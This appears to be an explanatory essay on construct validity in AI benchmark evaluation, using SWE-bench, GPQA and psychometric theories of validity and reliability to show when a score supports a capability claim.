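# Construct validity in AI capability evaluation: when a benchmark score supports a capability claim

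## What does a capability claim add to a benchmark score?

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a test score as a measure of a property that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Psychologists developed the concept for tests of people. It now matters in artificial intelligence because developers test their systems on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and then make much broader claims about what the systems can do. If a model answers mathematics problems correctly, for example, they credit it with mathematical reasoning in general. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), from the University of Oxford, describes this practice as common among researchers who work on large language models.

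A capability claim is a statement about what a system can do beyond the tasks in the test, so it adds an inference to the benchmark score. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues compare this kind of inference to a puzzle site congratulating its users on being smarter than 95% of chief executives because they finished a sudoku quickly. The site may have timed them accurately, but it is doubtful that a fast time shows they are clever.

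### How a score comes about

SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used programming benchmark, takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss shared code. Each task starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or request for a feature. The model receives the issue, which averages 195 words, and a copy of the project's code (a repository), which averages 438,000 lines. It must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change and how.

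The harness, also known as a scaffold, is the software that connects the model to the task. It supplies the prompts, tools and memory and sets the limits on time and text. The original SWE-bench tests used a simple harness that picked out files by keyword search and placed them in the prompt. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, resolved 1.96% of the issues this way. It resolved 4.8% of the same issues, under the same tests, when the researchers gave it the files that the real fix had changed. Newer harnesses let a model act as an agent that opens files, runs programs and reacts to the results over many steps before it submits its work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the harness and the model together.

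A grader then decides whether the work succeeded. The grader can be a person, another model or a program. In SWE-bench, a program applies the patch and runs the project's own tests. At least one test that failed before the real fix must now pass, and a median of 51 further tests check that the patch has not broken something else. A grader checks only what its designer thought to check. In a flight-booking task described by Anthropic, the grader marked the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 as failing, even though the model had found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better result for the customer than the designers had foreseen.

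The last step is an average. If *s* is 1 for a task that the system passes and 0 for one that it fails, the score on *n* tasks is

score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

so 400 passes in 500 tasks make 80%. The average discards the information about which tasks the system passed. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files, Claude 2 resolved 110 issues and SWE-Llama 13b, a smaller model that they had trained themselves, resolved 91. Yet Claude 2 solved only 42% of the issues that SWE-Llama had solved.

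An average score also doesn't show how consistently a system performs. A system can score 80% on 500 tasks by always passing 400 and always failing the other 100, or by having an 80% chance of passing each one. The second system would pass a given task three times running only about 51% of the time (0.8³). NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether a logical argument is valid, they were less consistent when asked the same question again.

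### Measurement, evaluation and claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that people tend to conflate when they announce results. In its example, a system attempts problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A measurement assigns a value, here 15 of 20 problems answered correctly. An evaluation interprets that value in context, here as proficiency in competition-level algebra. A claim asserts something based on the evaluation, here that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human does. All three rest on the same 15 answers, but the claim can be false even when the measurement is correct.

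The evidence a claim needs depends on what the claim is about. Some claims are about a criterion, an outcome that one can observe directly and use as a standard. Examples are accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook and whether a software project's maintainer accepts a patch. Other claims are about a construct, a property that one has to infer from behaviour, such as mathematical reasoning or software engineering ability.

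A researcher can test the claim that systems with high olympiad scores will also do well on the textbook by giving several systems the textbook questions. No comparable check exists for a claim about mathematical reasoning, so the researcher has to state what the construct includes, show that different tests of it agree with each other, and show that they agree less with tests of something else, such as recall of published solutions. Salaudeen and colleagues also point to a mixed case, in which someone argues from olympiad problems to mathematical reasoning and from there to the textbook. The conclusion can be checked, but until someone does so, the argument depends on the intermediate claim about mathematical reasoning.

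Keller, Steed and Bergman observe in a NIST blog post, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, that claims about capabilities often do not match what the benchmark measures. For example, a claim may be about mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measures accuracy on mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues took part in a review of more than 400 benchmarks, which found that about half of the papers did not clearly define what they intended to measure. Without that definition, users have to guess which claims a benchmark could support.

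### A ladder of claims

Take one result: the system passes the tests on 80% of 500 repository tasks. The figure is realistic, since Anthropic reports that language models went from 40% to over 80% in a single year on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench. A reader could draw any of these statements from it:

1. The system passed the tests on 400 of these 500 tasks.
2. It would pass about the same share of other tasks drawn the same way.
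3. It repairs bugs in unfamiliar repositories.
4. It can do a software engineer's work.

**The model passed these tasks.** This restates the measurement, so it is not yet a capability claim. It assumes that the grader ran correctly and that the evaluators reported the harness and the number of attempts. It does not assume that the tests were good, because the score records only that the model passed them, not that it fixed the bug.

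**It would pass others drawn the same way.** This claim requires using the 500 tasks as a sample. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different draw of tasks would have given a different score. For 80% on 500 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the formula is for independent tasks and tasks from one repository share code and conventions. A rival system that scores 82% has done better on this benchmark, but it is much less certain that it would do better on the next 500 tasks. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly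 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

A claim about tasks "drawn the same way" also covers fewer tasks than it seems to. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests and dropped every change that would not install or run properly, or that did not make at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the original pool. That population excludes bugs that nobody managed to fix and bugs that somebody fixed without changing the tests.

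**It repairs bugs in unfamiliar repositories.** This claim adds several new assumptions. One is that passing the tests means the bug is repaired, which is true only if the tests cover what the issue describes. Another is that other repositories resemble those in the benchmark. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects partly because these tend to be better maintained, with clearer contributor guidelines and better test coverage. A company's fifteen-year-old billing system may have none of these advantages, and it may not be written in Python. Success rates already varied between the 12 projects in SWE-bench, so there is little reason to expect a constant rate outside it.

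The claim's wording also goes beyond what SWE-bench tests. The benchmark includes feature requests, so its overall score does not measure bug repair alone. "Unfamiliar" is also a strong word for popular public code, since the models were probably trained on some version of it. Evidence for the claim would have to come from repositories that the model was not trained on. The claim can at least be stated in a checkable form, for instance that maintainers of such repositories would accept the system's patches.

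**It can do a software engineer's work.** This claim is about a broad construct. Engineers decide which problems deserve attention, find out what users meant, choose between designs, review colleagues' code and deal with failures in running services. A SWE-bench task begins after much of this work is done. Somebody has written the issue down, and the project has accepted a solution. These solutions change an average of 1.7 files and about 33 lines. To support the wider claim, an evaluator would have to define the work and gather evidence on the parts that repository tasks leave out. A better score on the same 500 tasks, even 100%, would not provide that evidence.

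### Why the same benchmark can be valid and invalid

The question "is this benchmark valid?" is therefore incomplete, because a score can only be valid for a particular claim. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, in a passage that Salaudeen and colleagues quote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Professional bodies in educational and psychological testing have endorsed this general view, though some theorists reject it.

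Salaudeen and colleagues apply it to GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that experts wrote in biology, physics and chemistry. They consider three claims that people might base on a high GPQA score:

- *The system answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences accurately.* The benchmark is direct evidence for this. The remaining doubts concern coverage, because the choice of experts may have favoured some subfields, and whether the result would carry over to other science tests.
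- *The system answers graduate-level scientific questions accurately, whatever their format.* This needs evidence that GPQA scores predict results elsewhere, for example on the examinations of real graduate programmes. The GPQA paper offers no such predictive evidence.
- *The system has general reasoning abilities that reach beyond human specialisms.* For this, somebody would have to show that GPQA scores agree with other measures of reasoning and do not simply track specialist knowledge or memorised material. Neither had been shown.

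Salaudeen and colleagues argue that researchers need not replace a benchmark just because it fails to measure reasoning. Evaluators cannot build a new test for every claim, and a score that is useless as evidence of general reasoning may be good evidence of something narrower. They also cite the argument that a test can be valid for a practical prediction even while experts dispute which construct it measures. If olympiad scores reliably predicted results in college linear algebra, someone who only wanted that prediction could use them. This argument is persuasive as long as the prediction has been tested, but it does not justify claims about reasoning.

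An unsupported capability claim may still be true. A system that scores 80% on repository tasks might be able to do much of an engineer's job, but the score alone is not sufficient reason to believe that it can.

### Who relies on capability claims

Developers make such claims most visibly when they release a model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks as central to the release and marketing of AI tools, and cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to obtain one high score. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model with state-of-the-art ability in software engineering, science and professional work. The post also reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. Neither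 score is evidence about software engineering, so a reader has to look for the tests behind each claim separately.

The reader also has to check which harness produced the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for the same model with the organisation's standard harness. The 99.9% comes from a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including The Next Web, compared the 99.9% with an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The two scores differed in both model and harness, but the outlets credited the whole difference to the model.

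Buyers depend on the same scores but have less information. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. A firm buying a coding agent needs to know how it will perform on the firm's own code, in the harness the firm will use. That goes well beyond what the published score measures, and finding out usually requires a trial on the firm's own tasks.

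In the European Union, capability claims have legal consequences. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have additional obligations. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page (consolidated version of July 2026), a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators are to evaluate with appropriate technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The article doesn't name a benchmark or set a passing score. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), which is the only number in the article. The European Commission can add benchmarks later, and can also place a model in this class by its own decision.

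The explanatory text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* page defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It adds that benchmarks for assessing them should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. This standard of validity is hard to meet, because generality is a construct and systemic risk depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes starting with principal components analysis, a statistical technique that condenses many models' scores on a varied set of existing benchmarks into a few numbers that summarise how the models differ. These numbers can identify the models that lead on those benchmarks,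 but the claim that a leading position also predicts systemic risk needs evidence from outside the benchmarks.

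## What is construct validity, and what do its theories demand?

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to decide what researchers should find out about a psychological test before its publication. Psychologists already knew how to check a test against an outcome, such as later job performance, or against a defined body of material, such as a list of words to spell. Neither method worked for a test of anxiety, because no single outcome settles who is anxious and nobody can list everything that anxiety includes. The committee introduced the term "construct validity" for these cases.

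Psychologists have since developed several accounts of what construct validity requires, and four of them matter for AI. The same test results can justify the claim "this model can reason" under one account but not another.

### Cronbach and Meehl: a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl, two members of the committee, set out the idea in full in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. These laws relate constructs to each other or to things that people can observe, and together they form a nomological network (from the Greek *nomos*, law). At least some of the laws must involve observations, since otherwise nobody could test them.

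In one of their examples, scores on a test called X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Further studies can help distinguish between these explanations. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

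Researchers can sometimes estimate how strongly evidence of this kind supports an interpretation. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a researcher defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. If the same test correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower bound on creativity's share is 0.60² = 36%. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the variation.

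To apply this account to the claim "this model can reason", a researcher has to begin with a theory of what reasoning is related to. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. The tasks under reasoning include continuing a sequence, judging a syllogism and planning a search with several steps. Freiesleben's example network predicts that reasoning goes together with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and that it is independent of emotional intelligence. The researcher builds a benchmark for each task, combines the results into capability scores, and checks whether the scores of many models show the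 predicted relations.

The evidence persuades only people who accept the network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. A result that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. Similarly, someone who thinks that good reasoners notice when a question rests on a false premise would not accept a high score on syllogisms as enough evidence of good reasoning.

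### Messick: one kind of validity, two threats

Cronbach and Meehl presented construct validity as one of four types of validity. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, argued that it is the only type. Checking whether a test covers the right material or predicts an outcome then provides evidence about what its scores mean. Messick also applied validity to actions based on scores. If a company assigns work to a model because of its reasoning score, the company has to justify both its interpretation of the score and the assignment, and the consequences of the assignment are part of the evidence.

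Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a paper of 1995, names two major threats:

- **Construct underrepresentation** means that the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. A reasoning benchmark made up only of syllogisms would leave out planning and finding patterns.
- **Construct-irrelevant variance** means that something other than the construct affects the scores. It can make a test too hard, as when a history test is full of long words and poor readers fail questions whose answers they know. It can also make a test too easy, as when a musician has to sight-read a piece that she has already practised. A model that has seen the benchmark's answers in training has the musician's advantage.

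A benchmark can have both problems at once, and Messick thought that every assessment does to some extent. It can also be hard to say which variation is irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers defined a broader construct, "mathematical power", that includes it. Similarly, an evaluator cannot say whether a model's poor grasp of English should lower its reasoning score until someone decides whether reasoning includes understanding the question.

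### Kane: an argument from score to use

Messick's account tells an evaluator what counts as evidence, which is almost everything, but offers little help with where to start. Michael Kane, who developed it further, organised the work as an argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt his approach to machine learning and write the basic form as

*M* ∧ *A* → *I*

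where *M* is the measurement, *A* the set of assumptions and *I* the inference that someone wants to draw. The measurement and the assumptions together should imply the inference. The evaluator states the inference, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each one, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge: if one fails, it does not help that the others are sound.

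The argument for "this model can reason" might start with the puzzles in the benchmark, then extend to similar puzzles, other kinds of reasoning test, reasoning itself, and finally a use such as checking contracts. If the evidence supported only the first two steps, the evaluator would have to make a narrower claim, such as that the model solves several kinds of logic puzzle. The decision to use it on contracts would need its own support, including evidence about the consequences of mistakes and whom they would affect.

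### Borsboom: the attribute must exist and cause the scores

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued that validity theory had become too complicated. In their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validity is then a property of the test, separate from its precision, and does not come in degrees.

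This account gives correlations a much smaller role. A bathroom scale does not measure height, even though height and weight correlate at about 0.8 in the general population, because the scale responds to weight. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study how the attribute produces the score rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

To show that a benchmark measures reasoning, a researcher would therefore need evidence that reasoning is a real attribute on which models differ, and that these differences cause the differences in their scores. The researcher could look for the relevant mechanism inside a model, disable it, and see whether performance falls on reasoning tasks but not on others. Meeting these conditions still would not settle how much of the attribute a model needs before it "can reason", because the conditions concern only differences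 between models.

### One result, four verdicts

Suppose a laboratory tests 40 models on benchmarks of syllogisms, sequences and planning. Scores on the three benchmarks correlate strongly with each other and with scores on working-memory tests, but hardly at all with scores on emotional intelligence. The laboratory announces that its best model can reason.

| Account | What the result supports | What is still missing |
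|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | The scores behave as the network predicts, so they are some evidence of reasoning for people who accept it | Tests of the network's other predictions |
| Messick | The scores have the expected relations to other measures | Evidence that the tasks cover reasoning, that memorised answers do not explain the scores, and that acting on them has acceptable consequences |
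| Kane | One step of the argument has support | A precise claim and use, with evidence for each remaining step |
| Borsboom and colleagues | Very little, since another cause, such as the size of the models, could produce the same correlations | Evidence that the attribute exists and causes the differences in scores |

The first and last rows are the hardest to reconcile. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary, because the causal account concerns what has to be true of the world and the argument-based account concerns how people can justify believing it. This is sensible for an evaluator, who can gather evidence under Kane's procedure and still admit that the attribute might not exist. But it does not resolve the disagreement about what a successful validation shows. Cronbach and Meehl hold that the match between network and data makes the test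 valid, while Borsboom and colleagues regard that match as at most evidence of validity.

### Reflective and formative constructs

The accounts also leave open whether the ability produces the scores or is made up of them, and evaluators often choose one view without noticing.

A construct is reflective if it causes the scores. For each task *i*, the usual model is

*xᵢ* = *λᵢθ* + *εᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is the score, *θ* the ability, *λᵢ* how strongly the ability affects this task and *εᵢ* everything else. Because the tasks share a cause, their scores should correlate. Leaving out one of many similar tasks makes the estimate of *θ* less precise, but does not change what *θ* is.

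A construct is formative if the scores compose it:

*C* = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *wₙxₙ*

The standard example is socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and the quality of someone's neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status on this index, but higher status does not cause the pay rise. The parts need not correlate, and leaving one out changes what the index means. To defend the index, its designer has to justify the choice of parts and their weights. On the causal account, such an index is not a measurement, although each of its parts may be one.

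The arithmetic of a benchmark average does not show whether the construct is formative or reflective. Freiesleben, for example, defines a model's reasoning score as a weighted average of its scores on the tasks, which is the formative equation. But anyone who says that a model solved the tasks *because* it reasons well is treating reasoning as reflective.

The difference between reflective and formative constructs matters most when scores don't correlate as expected. Suppose syllogism scores and planning scores are unrelated across models. This counts heavily against a reflective construct, because a strong common cause should make the scores rise and fall together. A formative index can still be useful, since a company that needs both skills can add the two scores. But a high total gives no reason to expect good results on a reasoning task outside the index.

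Training provides another test. If a developer trains a model only on syllogisms, the formative index rises because one of its parts has risen. A reflective claim that the model now reasons better also predicts that it will plan better. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argue that if coaching improves pupils' test results but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

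### How the idea reached AI

Early machine learning had less need of construct validity because its benchmarks supported narrower claims. By the late 1980s DARPA, the American defence research agency, was tired of grand promises about artificial intelligence. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it began to judge projects on defined problems with public training data and unseen test data. This practice, called the common task framework, suited problems such as speech recognition and translation, where funders wanted success on the task itself.

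Later papers often cite two works from 2021, one by Raji and colleagues and one by Jacobs and Wallach. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) credit Raji and colleagues with documenting how researchers stretched the common task framework to support claims about general abilities in vision and language. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, Raji and colleagues also argued that a benchmark can faithfully represent a task only if the task is well specified. Saxon and colleagues cite Jacobs and Wallach when they describe poor construct validity as a widely noted problem.

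Saxon and colleagues think the problem has since become worse, as developers have begun to claim general intelligence on the basis of many limited tests. They argue that a test can support a claim about an ability only if it requires that ability, which may be impossible to prove. For example, a scholar and an answer sheet can both score 100% on an exam. They also describe an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a nonexistent discount, which a court then made the airline pay. One could call this error a failure of rule-following or of common sense, depending on whether the chatbot's instructions included the policy. Neither label would have helped the airline predict the error, but a test built from its own policies might have.

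They advise anyone deciding whether to deploy a system to test it on the specific task instead of relying on general abilities, as a firm would by trying a coding agent on its own code. This advice is less useful for judging a model that millions of people will use for purposes nobody has listed, so others have tried to make claims about general abilities testable.

### Three proposals for language models

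Freiesleben argues that researchers should design a nomological network before they design a benchmark. He thinks Kane's procedure helps people justify inferences about a construct but gives them few ways to work out what the construct is. This matters for reasoning, morality and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want), because researchers disagree on what these words mean when applied to a model.

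This approach has a discouraging record in psychology. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers followed Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, while a researcher can easily run more benchmarks on the same models. This would solve the shortage of data but would not supply the good theory needed to make the network more than a set of correlations.

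Argument-based validity is the more practical starting point because an evaluator can match the amount of theory to the claim. The two proposals are less opposed than they may seem. Freiesleben is also the first author of *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, in which he and Zezulka say that an evaluator can include a nomological network, or another kind of theory, as one part of the argument. For a theoretical construct such as reasoning, they require a theory that explains the construct and relates it to others, and test data that represent the behaviour the theory connects with it. A claim about accuracy on similar questions needs neither. The danger is that an evaluator treats the argument as complete without defining its central term.

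Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, approach the problem through statistics. They argue that anyone who reads a score as a capability already relies on a theory of capability, usually without stating it. Most evaluators average the results, which amounts to classical test theory: each result is a true score plus random error, and every question is equally informative. Item response theory assumes something else. It gives the probability that a model answers question *i* correctly as

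*P* = *σ*(*aᵢθ* − *bᵢ*), with *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

where *θ* is the model's ability, *bᵢ* sets how difficult the question is and *aᵢ* how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones.

Accuracy and item response theory can rank the same models differently. Suppose a test has four questions with *b* = 0, two with *a* = 2 and two with *a* = 0.5. One model answers only the first pair correctly, and another answers only the second pair correctly. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but under item response theory, the abilities that best fit their answers are about +0.86 and −0.86, respectively.

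Another family of theories, cognitive diagnostic models, replaces the single ability with a list of skills that an AI model either has or lacks. The sum 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires addition and subtraction. The evaluator has to decide whether a question needs all its skills or just one of them, and allow for slips and lucky guesses. If reasoning is like this, no single number can describe a model's ability to reason.

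Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state and defend their choice of theory, and offer a form, the Evaluation Card, for doing so. They do not recommend one theory for every purpose. They also warn that these theories were made for people and treat people's mistakes as random, whereas a language model's results can shift systematically with the wording of a question. A score then becomes *θᵢ* + *sᵢ* + *εᵢ*, where *θᵢ* is the ability, *sᵢ* is this shift and *εᵢ* is random error. The evaluator can recover the ability only by assuming that the shifts average zero over all natural wordings. Most benchmarks contain only one wording of each question, so evaluators cannot use them to test this assumption.

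Stating a theory makes disagreements visible, but a value of *θ* does not show that anything in the model corresponds to it, because one can fit the equation to any set of right and wrong answers.

### Do language models have anything to measure?

The most basic objection to claims such as "this model can reason" is that the model may have nothing that should be called reasoning. Tests of human reasoning rely on the plausible idea that people have cognitive mechanisms which the tests engage, but a language model might produce similar answers by quite different means. If Borsboom and colleagues are right that an attribute must exist before anyone can measure it, a reasoning benchmark given to a model that doesn't reason would measure something else or nothing.

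One reply is to look for the attribute inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal components that produce particular behaviour, and finding one that drives reasoning across many tasks would answer the objection directly. Freiesleben considers the results so far too fragmentary, since they mostly concern narrow topics such as the city of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.

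Another response is to accept the objection and stop talking about measuring capabilities in models. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive because such language can help people describe and predict what models do, whether or not the attribute exists. As with the olympiad scores and the algebra textbook, this usefulness justifies using the language for predictions that researchers have tested, but not saying that reasoning *explains* the model's success.

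One could also say that the capability is the behaviour itself. The causal account then loses its distinctive claim, that the capability causes the scores, because doing well on one set of tasks does not cause a model to do well on another. This leaves only a pattern of relations between scores, which is close to Cronbach and Meehl's network.

Freiesleben defines reasoning by its place in the network, so that nobody has to establish first that it exists. He starts from the human theory because people who hear that a model can reason will assume it has the related abilities of a human reasoner, but he accepts that the theory may not transfer to models. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise advise against simply giving models tests designed for people, because it is unclear how a language model's workings compare with human thought.

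When the data do not fit the human theory, either the benchmarks are poor or the theory is wrong for models, and the mismatch alone cannot show which. For example, Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the theory does not predict. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers have only begun to validate them properly. That is reasonable for a new benchmark, but if researchers always blamed the tests, no result could count against the theory. Cronbach and Meehl set a limit by holding that nobody can maintain a claim about what a test measures when negative results keep recurring.

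If researchers revise the network instead, they change what "reasoning" means, as Freiesleben acknowledges. A model could then meet the new definition but lack abilities people expect of a good reasoner, such as keeping track of the earlier clauses of a long contract. A developer who still advertised the model as able to reason would have to tell customers how the new definition differs from the ordinary one.

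## Why can a reproducible score still be invalid?

The bathroom scale in Borsboom and colleagues' example gives almost the same reading each time someone steps on it, and a second scale of the same make will match it, but the reading does not measure height. Similarly, a laboratory can rerun a benchmark and outsiders can get the same score without learning whether the score measures the claimed capability.

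### Repeating a result

Researchers have several words for this kind of consistency. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, guidance from a professional body for computer scientists, defines three:

- *Repeatability*: researchers can reliably repeat their own result.
- *Reproducibility*: an independent group can get the same result with the original researchers' materials, such as their code and data.
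- *Replicability*: an independent group can get the same result with materials that it has developed itself.

In 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Other fields define the terms differently. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) quotes a chemistry textbook in which repeatability is how closely five measurements agree when one student makes them in quick succession with the same glassware, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when different people make them in different laboratories. Readers therefore have to check which meaning a paper uses.

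Reliability, a term from psychological testing, is the consistency of scores across repeated measurements. Researchers usually express it as a number between 0 and 1.

None of these properties depends on what the score means. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout, whom Plesser quotes, wrote in 1992 that judging whether computational research is reproducible no longer takes an expert, because "a clerk can do it". The clerk only has to run the program and compare two numbers. Such checks are still useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark evaluations, found that its scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA, match those that developers report. This makes misreporting unlikely, but it doesn't show what a high score is evidence of.

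### A score in three parts

Suppose that researchers give one benchmark to many systems. They can think of each system's score as a sum:

*X* = *C* + *S* + *E*

*C* is the part of the score that comes from the construct, such as software engineering ability. *S* is everything else that moves a system's score the same way each time, including contamination (test tasks or their solutions in the training data) and shortcuts that work only on the test. For example, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated. *E* is random error, which changes from run to run.

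Classical test theory combines *C* and *S* in its "true score", the average that someone would get over endless repetitions of a test. Petersen points out in the textbook chapter *Reliability* that this average can include systematic error. The name is misleading because a true score can be far from the construct.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true scores, as Lane, in *Measurement*, explains. Variance is the usual measure of how much scores differ. Assume that the three parts are uncorrelated and that, across the systems tested, *C* has a variance of 40, *S* of 50 and *E* of 10. The total is 100, and

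reliability = (40 + 50) / 100 = 0.90

correlation of *X* with *C* = 40 / √(100 × 40) = √0.40 ≈ 0.63

A reliability of 0.90 would look good in most reports. Yet only 40% of the variation in these scores comes from the construct.

Averaging more runs of the benchmark reduces *E*, because lucky and unlucky runs cancel out. With *k* runs, the variance of *E* falls to 10/*k*, but *S* is the same in every run, so its variance stays at 50.

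| Runs averaged | Variance of *E* | Reliability | Correlation with the construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

An evaluator would do better to reduce *S*. If changing the tasks halved its variance to 25, the correlation with the construct would rise to 0.73 after a single run. Reliability would fall slightly, to 0.87, because some of the consistency had come from *S*. Anyone who compared the two versions of the benchmark by reliability alone would therefore choose the original, even though it correlates less with the construct.

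The result also depends on which systems the researchers compare. Lane notes that reliability is a property of a test in a given population. The same is true of the correlation with the construct. Suppose the researchers test only the newest models, whose abilities are similar, so the variance of *C* is 4 instead of 40. If nothing else changes, reliability is still 0.84, but the correlation with the construct drops to 0.25. A benchmark that separates old models from new ones fairly well may be little help in identifying the best new model.

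Random error still limits how valid a score can be. A score cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability. In Lane's example, a test with a reliability of 0.81 can correlate with another measure at 0.90 at most. The benchmark above has a ceiling of √0.90 ≈ 0.95 but reaches only 0.63, so high reliability doesn't guarantee a high correlation.

Noise in the other measure further lowers the highest correlation a benchmark score can reach with it. *Comparison of different reliability estimation methods for single-item assessment* gives a formula by which two measures of the same thing, with reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.60, would correlate at only √(0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.73. If maintainers' verdicts on patches had a reliability of 0.60, even a good benchmark would appear to predict them only moderately well.

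The assumption that *C* and *S* are uncorrelated is often doubtful, because larger models may both repair bugs better and memorize more of their training data. If the covariance of *C* and *S* in the example were 20, the score would correlate with the construct at 0.80, and the benchmark would look much better. That correlation would hold only as long as ability and memorization rose together. Training a model on leaked answers, for example, would raise its score without improving its ability to repair bugs.

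### What the margin of error covers

As calculated in section 1, a score of 80% on 500 independent tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. This covers chance in which tasks the designers drew and random variation in the system's one attempt at each. Repeating the same 500 tasks and averaging the scores reduces only the random variation between attempts. A system that always passes the same 400 tasks would score 80% on every repeat, but it would probably get a different score on another 500 tasks.

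Tasks from the same project are not independent, which makes the true standard error larger. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplies nearly half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and five of the 12 projects supply over 80%. When tasks come in equal groups of *m* and results within a group correlate at *ρ*, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 12 equal projects and a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error would be about 3.1 points instead of the 1.8 points for independent tasks. The benchmark's tasks are less evenly divided among projects, so the same correlation would increase the standard error further.

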